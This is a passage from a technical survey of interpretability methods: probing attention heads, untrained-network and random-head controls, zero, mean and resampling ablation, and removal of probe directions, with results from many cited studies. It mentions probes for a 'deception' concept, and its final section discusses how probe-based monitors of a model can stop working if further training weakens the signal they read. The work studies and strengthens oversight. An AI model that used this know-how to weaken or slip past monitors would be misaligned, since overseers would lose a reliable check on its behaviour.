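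Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, tested whether a model's internal vectors reveal when it learned about something. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with a random alias, and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group of people after another. After six stages, linear probes on the residual stream distinguished people in the first stage from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people who were not in the probes' training data.

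The aliases were arbitrary, so the text alone should not reveal the stage. Two checks confirmed this: probes scored 50% on the same model before fine-tuning, and 50% on a copy trained on all six groups mixed together. The model before fine-tuning is a particularly clean untrained-model control because it had already been trained on language and lacked only the training in question.

The probes might still have detected a simple side effect of recent training, such as larger vectors or more confident predictions. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a model fine-tuned in two stages and calculated 13 statistics for each example. Six described the internal vector (its length, its largest entry and the first four moments of its entries), and seven described the scores for the next token, such as their entropy. They balanced each group of statistics jointly, because matching them one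 at a time could leave differences in their combinations. Dividing each of the six vector statistics into 15 ranges gives 15⁶, or about 11 million, possible combinations of ranges, called cells. They discarded examples until each cell held equal numbers from the two stages.

Balancing only 12,800 training examples across so many cells discards a lot of data, which could lower accuracy by itself. The researchers therefore compared each balanced probe with one trained on a random sample of the same size. At most of the last ten token positions, balancing on the vector statistics lowered accuracy no more than random sampling did, and the probes stayed far above 50%. At two or three positions, it lowered accuracy further. Balancing on the next-token statistics had a stronger effect, at two positions. Balancing on measures based on 20 sampled continuations of each prompt lowered accuracy by several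 points at most positions. At one position where the vectors from the two stages had the same distribution of lengths, a probe still scored about 70%.

Most of the signal therefore remained after balancing. But balancing rules out only the statistics that someone thought to measure, and the researchers don't know what the probes are detecting.

### What an untrained network passes on

The untrained-model control keeps the text, labels and architecture but replaces the trained weights with random ones. Random weights preserve a good deal of information about the text, so a probe on this network can score above chance.

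Suppose a random matrix reduces vectors from 4,096 entries to 128, with its scale set so that squared distances stay the same on average. The squared distance between any two vectors then typically changes by a fraction √(2/128), or 12.5%, and the distance itself by only about 6%. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the number of entries needed to keep every distance among N points within a given percentage of its original value grows only with the logarithm of N. Texts that were far apart stay far apart, so classes with a clear gap between them usually remain separable.

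The gap between the classes has to be large compared with the spread inside each class. The two round clouds discussed earlier, with noise in all 4,096 directions, lost most of their separation when reduced to 64 entries. Differences in vocabulary are easier to preserve, because an untrained network gives a word the same initial vector every time it occurs.

An untrained head also averages. BERT-base has vectors of 768 entries and usually starts with weights whose standard deviation is 0.02. If the entries of the normalised stream have a variance of 1, the scores that enter the softmax have a standard deviation of 768 × 0.02², or about 0.3. Most attention weights are then within about a third of being equal. The head's output is close to

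x = V × (average stream vector over the positions it can attend to)

where V is its random value matrix. In the first layer, this is a compressed bag of words. In later layers, random MLPs have altered the stream, but the original token vectors are still part of the sum. (In wider models, the same starting weights make attention less even.)

Random layers can contribute useful computation of their own. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* reports that transformers with random internal weights could learn decimal addition, modular arithmetic and bracket matching when training changed only their embedding layers. A probe's score on an untrained model therefore reflects what the architecture makes available as well as the information in the input text.

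*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* includes an informal version of the control on LLaMA-2-13B. Its author shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix along one dimension, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement, and trained new probes on the same statements about cities. The probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they could not exceed 75% on the XOR of the two or detect whether a statement was true. This is good evidence that a linear probe can't read truth from the words alone in this dataset, and that the XOR feature comes from training rather than random mixing. However, the test used only one shuffle of one model, and some scores fell below 50% because of how the small, balanced dataset was split.

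### Testing BERT against 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test. The correlations it found in a random network, described earlier, should disappear after correcting for multiple tests. A probe trained on the same kind of network also scored above chance. This correction does not remove that result, because the network passes on information about the input words.

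The test works like a permutation test and uses the same formula for the p-value, but researchers compare the trained model with copies that have new random weights instead of with shuffled labels. The paper used 100 copies for each of three tasks and evaluated all the probes with ten-fold cross-validation:

| Task | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
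| Whether a film review is positive | BERT-base, 1,000 sentences | every layer far above | no layer significantly above |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT-base, 500 sentences | far above | only the middle layers above |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m | far above, even at the embeddings | the final layers above |

For film reviews, the p-value was above the usual 0.05 threshold at every layer, meaning that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained BERT at each one. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The gap between the trained and random networks grew in the later layers, and with averaged sentence vectors and 1,000 examples, the test may have missed a moderate difference. Reviews are also full of words like "terrible", so a good bag-of-words score leaves little room for improvement.

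For parts of speech, the paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information. Most English words are usually used as one part of speech, so identifying the word is often enough to predict it. The paper recommends reporting the trained model's lead over the random networks, because accuracy above guessing reflects both what the model computed and what was already in its input.

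For the third task, predicting coordinates, the researchers used a different kind of random network, which kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45). With random layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher than the random ones, and the paper concludes that the model learns to encode spatial information beyond what the embeddings contain. This comparison alone can't establish that, because a trained network that only preserved the embeddings' 0.45 would also beat 0.38. To show that the trained layers add information, they would also have to score higher than the embeddings.

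### An untrained control for each head

None of these experiments probed individual heads, but the same method can be applied to them if each trained head is compared with all the random heads in the same layer. This is necessary because head 7 in a random copy has no special relation to head 7 in the trained model.

```
make 20 copies of the model with new random weights

for each copy:
    run every text and save x[layer, head] as before
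    fit and score a probe for every head,
        with the same split and settings
    random[copy, layer, head] = held-out accuracy

for each head of the trained model:
    lead = map[layer, head]
           - average of random[all copies, layer, all heads]

b = number of copies whose best head
    matches or beats the trained model's best head
p = (b + 1) / (20 + 1)
```

Using the best head of each copy allows for the luck of choosing among many heads. For the 5,918 TruthfulQA pairs, 20 copies require about 118,000 runs of the model and 20,480 probe fits, but no training of the model. What the result means depends on which weights are random:

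| Random part | What can still reach the probe | What the trained head's lead shows |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | which words occur, and roughly where | training helped, in the embeddings or later |
| All weights except the embeddings | also which words have similar meanings | training of the layers helped |
| Only the heads in the layer being tested | everything the earlier layers computed | training of this layer's heads helped |

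For an accuracy map, the most informative control is to randomise the heads in one layer. If the trained heads in layer 14 score up to 81%, and random heads given the same trained residual stream reach 80%, then the property is available to almost any head in that layer and the best trained head has no special role.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the residual stream as a control that takes little compute. This is useless for a linear probe refitted on the rotated vectors, because refitting can rotate the probe's weights to match and produce the same boundary. The rotations are informative only if the later layers run on the rotated stream.

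### Ten "self-consciousness" concepts in every head

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Imitation to Introspection*, produced some of the most ambitious head maps so far, and compared them only with guessing. They define self-consciousness by what a model can do: make information available for decisions and reports, and monitor its own computations. They divided this into ten concepts and built a set of two-option questions for each one, mostly by adapting existing benchmarks:

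| Concept | Source of questions | Number | Pattern of accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | SAD | 1,000 | rises in the middle, then levels off |
| Sequential planning | PlanBench | 785 | even throughout |
| Belief | FanToM | 870 | high only in the middle |
| Intention | IntentionQA | 1,000 | rises in the middle, then levels off |
| Self-reflection | FanToM | 870 | high only in the middle |
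| Self-improvement | PlanBench | 785 | rises in the middle, then swings |
| Deception | TruthfulQA | 817 | rises in the middle, then levels off |
| Known knowns | PopQA-TP | 3,350 | rises in the middle, then levels off |
| Known unknowns | SelfAware | 1,000 | rises in the middle, then swings |
| Harm | WMDP | 620 | rises in the middle, then levels off |

Chen and colleagues attached a correct or an incorrect answer to each question, recorded every head's output at the last token, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. They split the data randomly 4:1. The maps contain 97,280 probes, ten for each of the 9,728 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Mistral-Nemo and InternLM2.5-20B. In the 8B model, most concepts were easiest to detect in layers 10 to 16 and harder from layer 17 on. The patterns were similar across the four models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to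 the models' shared architecture, but it could also result from using the same questions for every model.

The 50% baseline is right for a probe that guesses between two equally common classes, apart from the luck of picking the best of so many heads. It doesn't account for clues in the wording. In the printed example of "known knowns", three paraphrases ask who produced the film *Kaaki Sattai*. The right answer is always Dhanush, but the wrong name changes. A random split is likely to put paraphrases of the same question in both the training and test sets, so a probe could learn to recognise the name. For self-reflection, every question asks what a character would know after hearing the whole conversation, so the informed answer is probably always correct. In the printed example, the wrong option describes the character as "unaware".

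### When "I do not know" is always right

The clearest case is "known unknowns", which is meant to capture whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. In one question, Vanessa and her friends earned a point for every 9 pounds of paper they recycled. She recycled 20 pounds and they recycled 16, and the question is how long it took. The model is then asked whether it knows the answer, with the options "(A) I do not know" and "(B) I know".

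Chen and colleagues took only questions that SelfAware marks as unanswerable, so "I do not know" is correct for all 1,000. The probe's label therefore depends only on which answer follows the question. What it takes to detect this depends on how the researchers attached the answers, and they don't specify whether they used the words or the letters:

| Attached answer | What is enough to separate the classes | Average-embedding baseline | Last-token embedding baseline |
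|---|---|---|---|
| The words | one extra "do not" | can reach 100% | 50%, since both answers end in "know" |
| The letter, with the options always in the printed order | A or B | can reach 100% | 100% |
| The letter, with the options in random order | matching the letter to its option | about 50% | about 50% |

When the options are in random order, the label is an XOR of the letter and the order of the options, so no single word determines it. For the probe to succeed, the head's output must reflect something about the options as well as the letter, but it need not reflect whether anyone could answer the question. In all three formats, a probe could score 100% even if every question were replaced by the same one.

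The published pattern isn't enough to determine which format they used. If the format used words, a head that attends to the previous token could supply the answer in the first few layers. A rise in the middle layers fits letters in random order somewhat better, but averaging over all the heads in a layer can hide a few early heads that score perfectly.

The models' own answers have the same weakness as a measure of self-knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 83.3% of the time and the worst model 23.4%, but a program that always chose "I do not know" would score 100%. Chen and colleagues interpret the differences partly as differences in caution, which is a safer interpretation than differences in self-knowledge.

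Adding answerable questions would settle what the probes read. The recycling question becomes answerable if it asks how many points the group earned, which is four. With equal numbers of both kinds, the label depends on the question and the answer jointly:

| Question | "I do not know" attached | "I know" attached |
|---|---|---|
| How long did it take them? | correct | incorrect |
| How many points did they earn? | incorrect | correct |

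The answerable questions should be ones the tested model can solve, since otherwise "I do not know" would be the honest reply. Running the original probes on these new questions, without refitting, would be a quick test. A probe that detects only "I do not know" would label that reply correct every time and score 0%, while one that tracks whether the reply is correct would stay well above 50%. The accuracy of a probe refitted on both kinds of question would be evidence that the model had learned in training to relate the answer to the question only if it beat both the 75% limit for separate cues and the accuracy obtained from untrained heads given the same texts.

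## Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even if a probe beats every control described so far, it shows only that training put a property into a head's output. To find out whether the model uses the property from that output, researchers have to change the output while the model runs and see whether the model's answers change. The usual method is ablation, which replaces the head's output with a value that carries less or no information about the text.

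### Ignored heads and heads with substitutes

A head with an accurate probe may have no effect on the task because later layers don't use what it adds to the residual stream. Each later head and MLP reads the stream through its own weights. If those weights don't respond to the direction that carries the property, the information reaches the end of the network without affecting the answer. For example, if a head copies a city's name to later tokens, a probe on that head can accurately identify the city even when the question is about something else.

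The model may also use the property but get it from several heads, so that removing one makes little difference. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found a clear case in a layer with 16 heads. The intact model scored 0.843 on the test task:

| Heads removed | Score |
|---|---|
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 0.847 |

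The four separate losses add up to 0.366, about half of the 0.692 lost when all four heads are removed together. Tests on single heads therefore understate the group's effect. They also don't settle the role of head 3, since removing only the other three might do as much damage as removing all four. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) removes heads in groups because parallel paths can compensate for the loss of any one head. The truthfulness heads in LLaMA-7B probably overlap in the same way, since a probe on all 1,024 heads did barely better than a probe on the best one.

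A test can also show no effect because it is insensitive. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. It ranked the 324 heads by how well their attention matched known links between genes. Disabling the top heads did not change the model's score for predicting the effects of disturbing a gene. The paper concludes that the information is spread across the whole network. But disabling the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 also left the score at 0.704, so the score may hardly depend on either those heads or those MLPs.

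### Zero, mean and resampled outputs

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the head's output. Write the output as x = μ + δ, where μ is the head's average over a reference set of texts and δ is the deviation on the current text. A probe can use only δ to tell examples apart, because μ is the same for all of them. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the output to 0, which removes both μ and δ.
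- Mean ablation sets it to μ, which removes only δ.
- Resampling ablation sets it to μ + δ′, where δ′ comes from a different text.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output, since there is no reason to expect the head's neutral output to be zero. It also describes optimal ablation, which replaces the output with whichever constant harms the model's predictions least.

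An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose one entry of a head's output is 11 for true statements and 9 for false ones, so a probe on it is always right. Model A answers "true" when this entry is above 10 and "false" otherwise. Model B gets the truth of the statement from another head, but its later layers work only if this entry is above 5, and otherwise it guesses. With equal numbers of true and false statements, their accuracies are:

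| Replacement | New value of the entry | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 or 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Mean | 10 | 50% | 100% |
| Output from a random statement | 11 or 9 | 50% | 100% |
| Output from a statement with the opposite label | 9 or 11 | 0% | 100% |

Zero ablation makes the two models look the same, although only model A uses the information about truth. A large drop under zero ablation shows that the model depends on something from the head, which may only be a constant. A large drop under mean or resampling ablation is better evidence because it shows that the model depends on the part of the output that varies, though it may depend on something other than the property the probe detects. Taking the replacement from a nearly identical text, with "Spain" in place of "France", narrows down what that something is. Under any of these methods, a small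 drop shows only that the model can perform nearly as well without the head.

Model B's problem occurs in practice. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) notes that zeroing a head can hurt performance a lot even if the head adds the same value whatever the text. In that paper's small model, mean ablation of all the first-layer heads raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that zeroing an irrelevant head can give later, relevant components inputs unlike any seen in training. When it reduced a model to the components needed for one task, it had to keep more components under zero ablation.

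The average used in mean ablation may be a value that never occurs, like the 10 in the example. Resampling avoids this problem by using real outputs, but in a balanced dataset, half of the random replacements carry the correct label by chance. *Successor Heads* (2023) found that switching between mean ablation and resampling had little effect on its results. The choice between zero and mean ablation can matter more. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), mean ablation of either of two groups of heads lowered a score from about 60 to about 50, so it hardly distinguished the groups. Zero ablation caused large drops, which the paper interprets only as evidence that the model needs the heads' complete output.

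### Removing the right numbers

Ablation code can also remove the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined existing code meant to remove a head of GPT-2 small by zeroing its share of the attention block's output. The model has already mixed the heads by that point, so the code should zero the head at the input to the output projection, which is also the right place for a probe. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured in the two places were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.06), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

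How researchers measure the damage also matters, because accuracy can miss it. In Huang's main task, GPT-2 small completed a repeated list of four words correctly 99.5% of the time, and its confidence could fall a long way without changing any of those answers. On simple sums it scored 0%, so its accuracy could not fall. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which changes with the model's confidence in both cases.

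Huang ranked the heads on half of the 200 word lists and tested the top five on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, which divides its probability by about 1.5. The average was 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the selected five. It is doubtful that the five heads matter specifically for copying, because removing them also hurt performance on the sums, and the difference between the tasks was not significant (p = 0.078, or 0.274 in a larger rerun).

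Huang chose the heads because removing them caused damage, so it isn't surprising that removing them does more damage than removing random heads on new examples from the same task. The comparison would be more informative for heads chosen by probe accuracy, because an accurate probe doesn't guarantee that removing the head has any effect.

### Random heads from the same layers

Random heads are a fair comparison only if they resemble the selected ones in other respects. Suppose all the selected heads are in the middle layers, and removing almost any middle-layer head hurts the model. A random set drawn from the whole network would include many heads that matter less, so the selected set would look special when only its location was. The usual remedy is to draw the same number of random heads from each layer:

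```
S = the 48 heads with the most accurate probes

on questions not used to choose S:
    real = fall in the log-probability of the right answer
           when S is mean-ablated

    repeat 250 times:
        for each layer:
            draw as many heads as S has there,
                from the heads outside S
        random[i] = the same fall for the drawn heads

b = number of random sets with a fall of at least real
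p = (b + 1) / (250 + 1)
```

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, made this kind of comparison with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They scored each head by its attention to the part of the image the question was about, and selected the top 100 heads, about 9% of the total. They did this for all 12 combinations of two question types, two image collections and three places to read the attention from: the last token of the prompt, the question's tokens, or the tokens of the model's answer.

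To test whether the model needed a set, they stopped its heads from attending to the image while the model chose which of four objects a photograph showed. The score is the loss in the probability of the right answer, minus the loss when the photograph showed none of the four. They compared each set with 20 random sets matched by layer, and with 20 more in which every head also had a similar overall level of attention to images:

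| Where they read the attention | Range of scores | Sets that beat all 20 draws matched by layer | Sets that beat all 20 draws also matched by image attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question tokens | 0.036 to 0.126 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Answer tokens | 0.010 to 0.038 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Last token of the prompt | −0.009 to 0.002 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The four sets from the last token had p-values of 0.24 or more. With only 20 draws, no set can be significant after correction for 12 tests, however large its effect, because the smallest possible p-value is too high. Kadir and Sonntag therefore compared each of the two strongest sets with 250 layer-matched sets. Both had larger effects than all 250, by 17 and 19 standard deviations, and remained significant after correction. Masking either set lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.995 to about 0.88.

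Blocking attention to the image has no effect on a head that already ignores it, so a random set full of such heads would be too easy to beat. Matching the random heads on image attention addresses this, but in this study the stricter matching didn't weaken any of the results. Attention to the image also wasn't enough to make a head necessary, since the 100 heads that attended most to images in general scored −0.002.

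The token positions at which the heads were masked mattered more. Masking the strongest set only at the question and option tokens did as much damage as masking it everywhere, while masking it only at the last token did none. These heads therefore made their contribution before the last token. An accuracy map made at the last token could miss such heads, or favour later heads that only pass the result along.

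Kadir and Sonntag also steered each set by forcing its heads to attend to one part of the image. No set steered the model's answer better than random heads from the same layers. On their steering score, 0 means no effect and 1 means complete control, and single random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. Two earlier studies of visual heads each used only one random set, whose score could have been anywhere in a similar range. But in a small trial with weaker steering, several of the selected sets seemed to beat random ones.

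These heads were chosen by attention score, not probe accuracy, so the results don't show whether heads with accurate probes are necessary. Masking also blocks only the heads' attention to the image and leaves their attention to text intact, unlike a full ablation. The method still applies to probe-selected heads, because ranking heads by probe accuracy also relies only on observing the model. A test of those heads could match control heads on output size as well as layer, since removing a large output may do more damage whatever information it carries. The steering result also shows why it matters that the original truthfulness study lacks a comparison with random heads.

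Matching the random heads by layer doesn't help if the selected heads share some other useful property. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studied how 12 models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Mean-ablating induction heads harmed performance more than ablating random heads. But induction heads also tend to score well as function vector heads, whose outputs represent which task the examples demonstrate. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as ablating random heads. Similarly, if heads with accurate truth probes also tend to carry the topic of the question, ablating them could lower accuracy because it removes information about the topic.

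### Heads that respond to writing in images

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, compared selected and random heads in several image models, with results that differed from model to model. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can be fooled by writing: it may classify a photograph of a cat with the word "Goose" on it as a goose. Liu and colleagues looked for heads that respond to writing and stopped them from passing on information from the image. The table shows the change in accuracy on images with misleading words, in percentage points, for five versions of CLIP. The random sets had the same number of heads and came from the same late part of the network:

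| Version of CLIP | Selected heads | Average of 20 random sets | Best of 20 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

The selected heads beat every random set on all five versions, but they beat the best random set by only 0.2 points on the largest version.

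The selection mattered less when Liu and colleagues applied the method to the image-processing part of Gemma-3 12B, a model that answers questions about images. They set the selected heads' outputs to zero and compared this with one random set that had the same number of heads in each layer. These are the percentages of 3,166 questions answered correctly:

| Questions | No ablation | Selected heads | Random heads |
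|---|---|---|---|
| Without misleading words | 94.8 | 94.6 | 94.3 |
| Easy | 50.7 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| Medium | 48.6 | 49.7 | 49.6 |
| Hard | 46.7 | 46.9 | 46.0 |

On the easy and medium questions, random heads did as well as the selected ones, so the gain of one point is not evidence that the method found the right heads. On the hard questions, the selected heads did better by 28 answers. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their selection beats random heads in models of this kind. In a third type of model, InternVL3.5-8B, some heads responded clearly to writing, but ablating the selected heads made no practical difference, changing the number of correct answers by at most three on any set of questions.

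Liu and colleagues also measured how well one of their selection scores predicted the effect of suppressing each head individually. The rank correlation was 0.71 in the smallest CLIP model and 0.40 in ViT-H/14. A score based only on observing heads can therefore help identify which ones matter, but not reliably. Calculating the same correlation for probe accuracy would show directly how well it predicts the effect of suppressing a head.

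### Removing the probe's direction

Ablating a whole head removes everything it carries, not just the property of interest. A more targeted method removes only the direction that the probe reads. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length one, the method replaces a vector h with

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

The probe then gives every example the same score. Researchers often take a large fall in the model's accuracy as evidence that the model needs the property, and no fall as evidence that it doesn't.

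Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because other directions can carry the same property. Suppose a vector contains the label y twice, h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first entry. Ablating that entry gives h′ = (0, y), and a newly trained probe can read y from the second entry. The model fails if its later layers use the first entry and is unaffected if they use the second. The vector still contains the label in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the model needs it.

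Jiang tested this on small transformers and other sequence models, at whole layers rather than single heads. The models had to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones (parity), the combined effect of successive rearrangements of three objects, or the depth of nested brackets. After Jiang removed one direction, a newly trained probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained models. In the best truthfulness head in LLaMA-7B, a second probe perpendicular to the first still beat chance, which suggests the same problem.

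A more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang stopped at 100 directions out of 128 if that point had not come. As a control, Jiang removed the same number of random directions, and expressed each loss as a share of the model's accuracy above chance:

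loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On parity and the rearrangements, removing one direction had reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 4%. On brackets, removing 100 random directions reduced the transformer's performance by 59%, so Jiang compared the methods at 32 directions. At that number, removing the probes' directions reduced the transformer's performance by 83%, and removing random ones reduced it by 4%.

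These results support probing, because in most cases the models depended on the information that the probes had found. The one clear exception was a model trained on parity, which still solved the task though removing 23 directions brought new probes down to chance. It may not have needed the information at that layer, or it may have kept it in a nonlinear form. In larger pretrained models, Jiang usually reached the limit on how many directions to remove before the probes fell to chance. Removing the directions still eliminated most of these models' accuracy on parity, 71% for Pythia-160M and 89% for Mamba-130M.

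In Pythia-160M, the bracket probe was most accurate at layer 11, at 98.8%, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7, where the model lost 30 points. For attention heads, Jiang's check would mean ablating the selected heads and then training a new probe on the residual stream a layer or two later. If that probe is still accurate, the property has another route through the network, so a small drop in the model's performance doesn't show that the property is unnecessary.

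### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

A single probe can combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) separated the two for a truth probe on the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from 16,384. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and once by how strongly small changes in each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

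They then removed features while the model, under instructions to answer wrongly, judged 1,600 factual statements. Removing features that were on both lists changed 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing equally large sets that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller on statements they had not used for the rankings, where removing shared features changed 12% of the answers, probe-only features 8.5%, and random features 1%.

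The shared features were bound to do well because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the answer. The comparison between 6% and 1% is more informative. It shows that the probe's weights help to find features that matter, but not very well. Removing the probe-only features also shifted the probe's own score about five times as much as removing the shared ones. A large weight in a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the corresponding feature. Some of these weights may only cancel noise, as in the earlier example of truth and formal wording.

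### Grammar probes in 32 language models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with more accurate grammar probes make fewer grammatical errors, as one might expect if models use the grammatical information that probes find. It covered 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The probes used the residual stream, or its equivalent, to predict which words in a sentence depend on each other. The grammar test was BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs, each with one acceptable sentence and one that contains an error. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

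Probe accuracy didn't reliably predict BLiMP accuracy. For the standard probe, a ten-point increase in score was associated with an increase of only 1.3 points on BLiMP, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The relationship was significant for only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, anaphor agreement, as in the choice between "himself" and "herself". Agarwal and colleagues doubt even this result, because a control probe trained on similarities in word meaning also predicted performance on one of the grammar tests, which it should not have done.

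The results for single sentences were no better. In three of four difficult tests, the probe was scored on whether it found the grammatical link that should decide the answer, such as the one between a subject and its verb. For most models, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only 40% to 60% of cases, about as often as two unrelated coin flips would match.

This is strong evidence against using a grammar probe's score to estimate how well a model handles grammar. It is weaker evidence that the models don't use the information, because the study didn't alter any model's internal vectors. The models also differ in size, design and training data, which could hide a real relationship. And a model might use the right link and still score the wrong sentence higher because its words are more common.

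### What steering and monitoring require

The best evidence that models respond to what head probes find comes from steering. In the truthfulness and sycophancy studies, steering heads whose probes were accurate changed the models' answers more than steering them in random directions did, so later layers must respond to these directions. But a model can respond to an unusually large shift along a direction that hardly affects its answers on ordinary text.

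The outputs of a few heads can be enough to make a model perform a task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, averaged the outputs of 20 heads over prompts with instructions for a task, such as naming a country's capital. They then added the sum of these averages to the residual stream while the model read prompts with no instructions. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50%. They had chosen the heads for their effect on the model's answers, not by probing, so the result doesn't test how well probes find such heads.

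Part of a model's internal activity can be enough to produce an answer without being necessary for it. In the parity task, Jiang copied one layer's vector from one run of a pretrained Mamba model into another, which restored 97.5% of the difference between the two runs' outputs. But removing any single probe direction from the model had almost no effect.

A probe used for monitoring has to be accurate on new inputs, but it doesn't have to read a cause of the model's behaviour. For example, the attention probe on DeepSeek-R1 could often predict the model's final answer before the model had finished reasoning, and someone who only wants that prediction doesn't need to know whether the model uses what the probe reads. The same is true of a probe that flags high-stakes conversations.

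Still, a monitor could be less dependable if it relies on a signal the model doesn't use. Further training could weaken that signal until the monitor stops working, without making the model any worse at its task. Testing the probe on newly labelled conversations after each round of training would catch this, even if no one knows what the head does.
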